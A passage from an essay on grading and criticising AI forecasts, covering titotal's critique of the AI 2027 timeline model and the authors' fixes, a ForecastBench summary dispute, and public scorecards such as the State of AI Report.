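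Kokotajlo's forecasts soon moved the other way. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Patel wrote in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", which could again refer to either a mode or a median. Patel also reports that Kokotajlo puts the probability of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at over 50%, a forecast that is much easier to grade.

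Future critics will also need to check what the project's forecasts assume about the pace of AI development. Since August 2026, they have assumed that it goes as fast as is technically possible. If governments slow AI down and the milestones come late as a result, the forecasts won't have been wrong. The project admits that it was unclear about this before, and that some of its forecasters had used different assumptions from those in its published documents.

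### The equations behind the date

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the computational physicist titotal examined the code used to support an early date and objected mostly to the model's structure rather than the date.

One version of the model extends METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks. It begins at 15 minutes and lets the horizon grow until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. The authors gave about 45% of their probability to "superexponential" growth, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for *n* doublings is then

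4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings it includes, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years. titotal pointed out that this happens whatever the starting horizon. Getting from 15 minutes to ten years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, takes about 16 doublings and 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, takes 52 doublings and 45 months, only eight months more.

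Lifland and colleagues (2025) answer in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that a less capable AI should also start with a longer doubling time. Under their rule, growing from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 160 years. This answers the thought experiment well, but it doesn't show that each doubling takes 10% less time. Lifland had earlier conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary.

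The authors accepted several other objections.

| titotal's objection | Authors' reply | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Run backwards, the model implies that AI was slowing research down in 2022 | Accepted: a coding error | The median moved nine months later |
| Shorter delays between training and release are not evidence of faster growth | Accepted | They removed the argument |
| A widely shared graph didn't come from the model | Accepted | They revised the graph and its description |
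| The simulation didn't use the curve fitted to RE-Bench, a benchmark | Partly accepted: the curve had informed their estimates | They clarified the text and left RE-Bench out of the next model |
| Superexponential growth gets too much weight | Rejected | They now think 45% was too low |

The coding error was about how much AI speeds up AI research. The model had this factor rising from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 with superhuman coders. Halfway there, the code took the geometric mean, 3.06. Lifland had meant to do this only for the part above 1, which gives

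√(0.1 × 7.5) + 1 = 1.87

The faulty version made research speed up too early. It also gave factors below 1 for the past, as if researchers had worked more slowly with AI than without it.

titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems with this version, and the authors found a few more themselves. Fixing them all moved its median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid each critic $500. titotal had also wrongly accused the authors of leaving a parameter out of their write-up and called this a falsehood. He apologised after finding the parameter in a table.

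The dispute over the graph also affects how to grade the story. By early 2026, METR's time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that matched the story, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph. The project was right to give both numbers. The 66% is the grade for the published forecast, because the graph is what most readers saw, while the 104% is better evidence of whether the model was any good.

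None of this depends on when superhuman coders arrive. If they arrive in August 2027, the original median will have been exactly right even though the code had an error. Arrival in 2035 wouldn't show that a 30% chance by the end of 2027 was unreasonable. To show that a forecaster reasoned badly, a critic therefore has to examine the reasoning or collect enough results to rule out luck.

titotal didn't offer a forecast of his own because he thought it would also be very shaky. He did show that two curves with three parameters each could fit METR's data about equally well, although one reached infinity by 2030 and the other reached only a few months. Lifland and colleagues liked this part of the critique, but they argue that people still have to make decisions, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply by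 a blogger who admired the critique, makes a similar case.

A critic can be right about a coding error without having a better forecast, but someone who claims that a forecast is too high should be willing to give a lower one. Ege Erdil, Kokotajlo's opponent in Patel's debate, puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20%. If that happens, the result will favor Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's by at least 2.5 to 1. Otherwise, the result will favor Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1.

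### A dispute over a summary

In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a LEAP survey on when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a blog post about the results, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment objected that the full report "tells a very different story".

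The blog post left out some of what forecasters said in the report. Many thought AI had an advantage on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sport, but struggled with geopolitics. Others raised the problems described earlier, that the human forecasts were old and that many AI systems were tested. Superforecasters were among the most explicit about these doubts. Someone who expects AI to win early because the test favors it would probably not want to be called bullish about AI forecasting.

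But Good Judgment's complaint goes too far. In the same passage of the blog post, which Good Judgment quotes in full, the institute wrote that the significance of the achievement "is debated". The superforecasters also did give the earliest date. The institute acknowledged the doubts but left out the reasons for them. It could have avoided the problem by writing that superforecasters expected AI to beat the benchmark soonest, but that many doubted this would show better judgement.

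Good Judgment's own evidence has similar gaps. Good Judgment quotes several superforecasters but doesn't report how many agreed with them. One of those quoted thought that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI, which doesn't support the complaint that the test is too easy. Good Judgment also describes superforecasters as almost 50% more accurate than the best AI system on market questions, based on error scores of 0.40 and 0.59. The AI system's error was almost 50% larger, but one could equally say that the superforecasters' error was about a third smaller.

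One test of a critic's fairness is whether they would make the same objection if the result had gone the other way. Good Judgment does fairly well on this test. When the institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity, Good Judgment objected to the old human forecasts, but it had already raised that objection in February, when superforecasters were still ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) discusses the benchmark's limits alongside the superforecasters' lead.

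Other people think the benchmark is unfair to AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained that it compares a single model's forecast with the median of many people's forecasts. This objection is reasonable too, because medians usually beat individuals. Both objections can be right, and mentioning only one gives a misleading picture of the benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would address the problem of old forecasts better than arguing about wording would.

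### Keeping score in public

Scorecards are another way to hold forecasters to account. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's. By its 2026 edition, it had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). Its accuracy is 48% if partial hits count as misses and 67% if they count as hits.

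| A partial hit counts as | All 69 predictions | The ten from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A miss | 48% | 20% |
| Half a hit | 57% | 45% |
| A hit | 67% | 70% |

The predictions from 2025 look either much worse than the overall record or slightly better, depending on the scoring rule. The authors publish the count of each grade and a reason for every verdict, so readers can apply whichever rule they prefer. They choose and grade the predictions themselves, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

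Even a strict count doesn't show how good the forecasts were, because the predictions don't come with probabilities. Getting 33 hits would be impressive if each prediction had a 30% chance of coming true, since we should then expect about 21, but poor if each had a 60% chance, since we should then expect about 41. The authors say most of their predictions are about unlikely events, but they chose those events, and nobody recorded how unlikely they seemed at the time.

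Luck matters more when the record is broken down by subject. An analysis of the predictions made up to 2024 found 75% accuracy for industry and 38% for geopolitics, but only four predictions were about geopolitics, so changing one from a miss to a hit would raise the 38% to 63%. Some of the misses were also errors of timing. In 2018, the forecasters predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. They were right to keep the verdict, because the deadline was part of the prediction, and to explain what happened later.

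An essay that wasn't written as a list of predictions is harder to grade. In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. A mid-2026 scorecard picks out eight of the essay's claims and rates three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. "On track" is a weaker verdict than "correct", because some of those predictions could still fail.

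The scorecard's author also discusses two claims outside the eight, about AI revenue and about how big a leap the new models would seem, and judges both to have been behind schedule. Counting them as failures would change the tally from three on track and one wrong to three on track and three behind or wrong. He was open about leaving them out, but a reader who saw only the headline count wouldn't know.

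The claim he marked as wrong was that open-source AI would fade. Models that anyone can download were only three to six months behind the best private ones. He admits that Aschenbrenner could have meant only that the very best models would stay private, which was still true. He used the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depends on it. His reason is fair, but a critic who chooses the less favorable reading should show that the author would accept it, or at least quote the original passage. Participants in the adversarial collaboration described earlier had to summarize each other's views for much the same reason.

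The scorecard's author wrote down what would change each verdict, and others should do the same. For example, he would reopen the verdict on open-source AI if the gap grew to more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row. This makes it harder for him to defend a bad verdict later by changing the standard. Todd also graded his own forecasts alongside those of experts, superforecasters and company leaders. This is a good safeguard because a wrong forecast is weaker evidence against any one forecaster when events surprised everyone.

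### Harsh words and suspected motives

titotal could have left the word "bad" out of his title. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, thanked him for the substance of the critique in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* but thought the title was needlessly hostile. Readers then argued about whether the word was an attack on the authors' status, and whether people who complained about that were applying the same standard to *AI 2027*.

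Titotal's use of "bad" in the title of his critique is defensible. *AI 2027* had almost a million visitors within a few weeks, and he thought people were making life decisions based on a model with serious flaws. A polite title might have suggested that he had only minor corrections. The later changes to the model were large enough to justify a clear warning.

But "bad" doesn't tell readers what is wrong. "The graph doesn't come from the model" is just as damaging, and anyone can check it. Strong words also make mistakes more serious, as titotal found when he had to withdraw the word "falsehood". Good Judgment had a sound objection to the 2024 forecasts in July, but it also called the institute's announcement a "clickbait claim". That accused the institute of wanting attention, and Good Judgment offered much less evidence for it.

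Accusations about motives need evidence of their own. It would be reasonable to suspect a forecaster who deletes old predictions, keeps using a graph after learning that it is wrong, or makes errors that nearly always favor whoever pays them. The *AI 2027* team used a misleading graph, but they apologised for it, paid people who found mistakes, and published a correction that made their story look less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise corrected its LEAP report after a critic objected to the scenario question.

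A financial interest alone is weaker evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* disclosed that the firm of one team member, Jonas Vollmer, had invested early in Anthropic. Excitement about AI could raise the value of that investment, but the story's warnings could also lead to regulation that lowered it. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to play down progress by AI forecasters, but that doesn't change the fact it pointed out, that the human forecasts on ForecastBench are old. Readers should know about these interests and check the claims more carefully because of them.

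Suspicion of motives is also hard to disprove. When Kokotajlo moved his dates later, a critic could say he was covering up a failed prediction, and when he moved them earlier, that he was seeking attention. A forecaster who expects that reaction has a good reason to stop publishing dates, or to make them too vague to grade.
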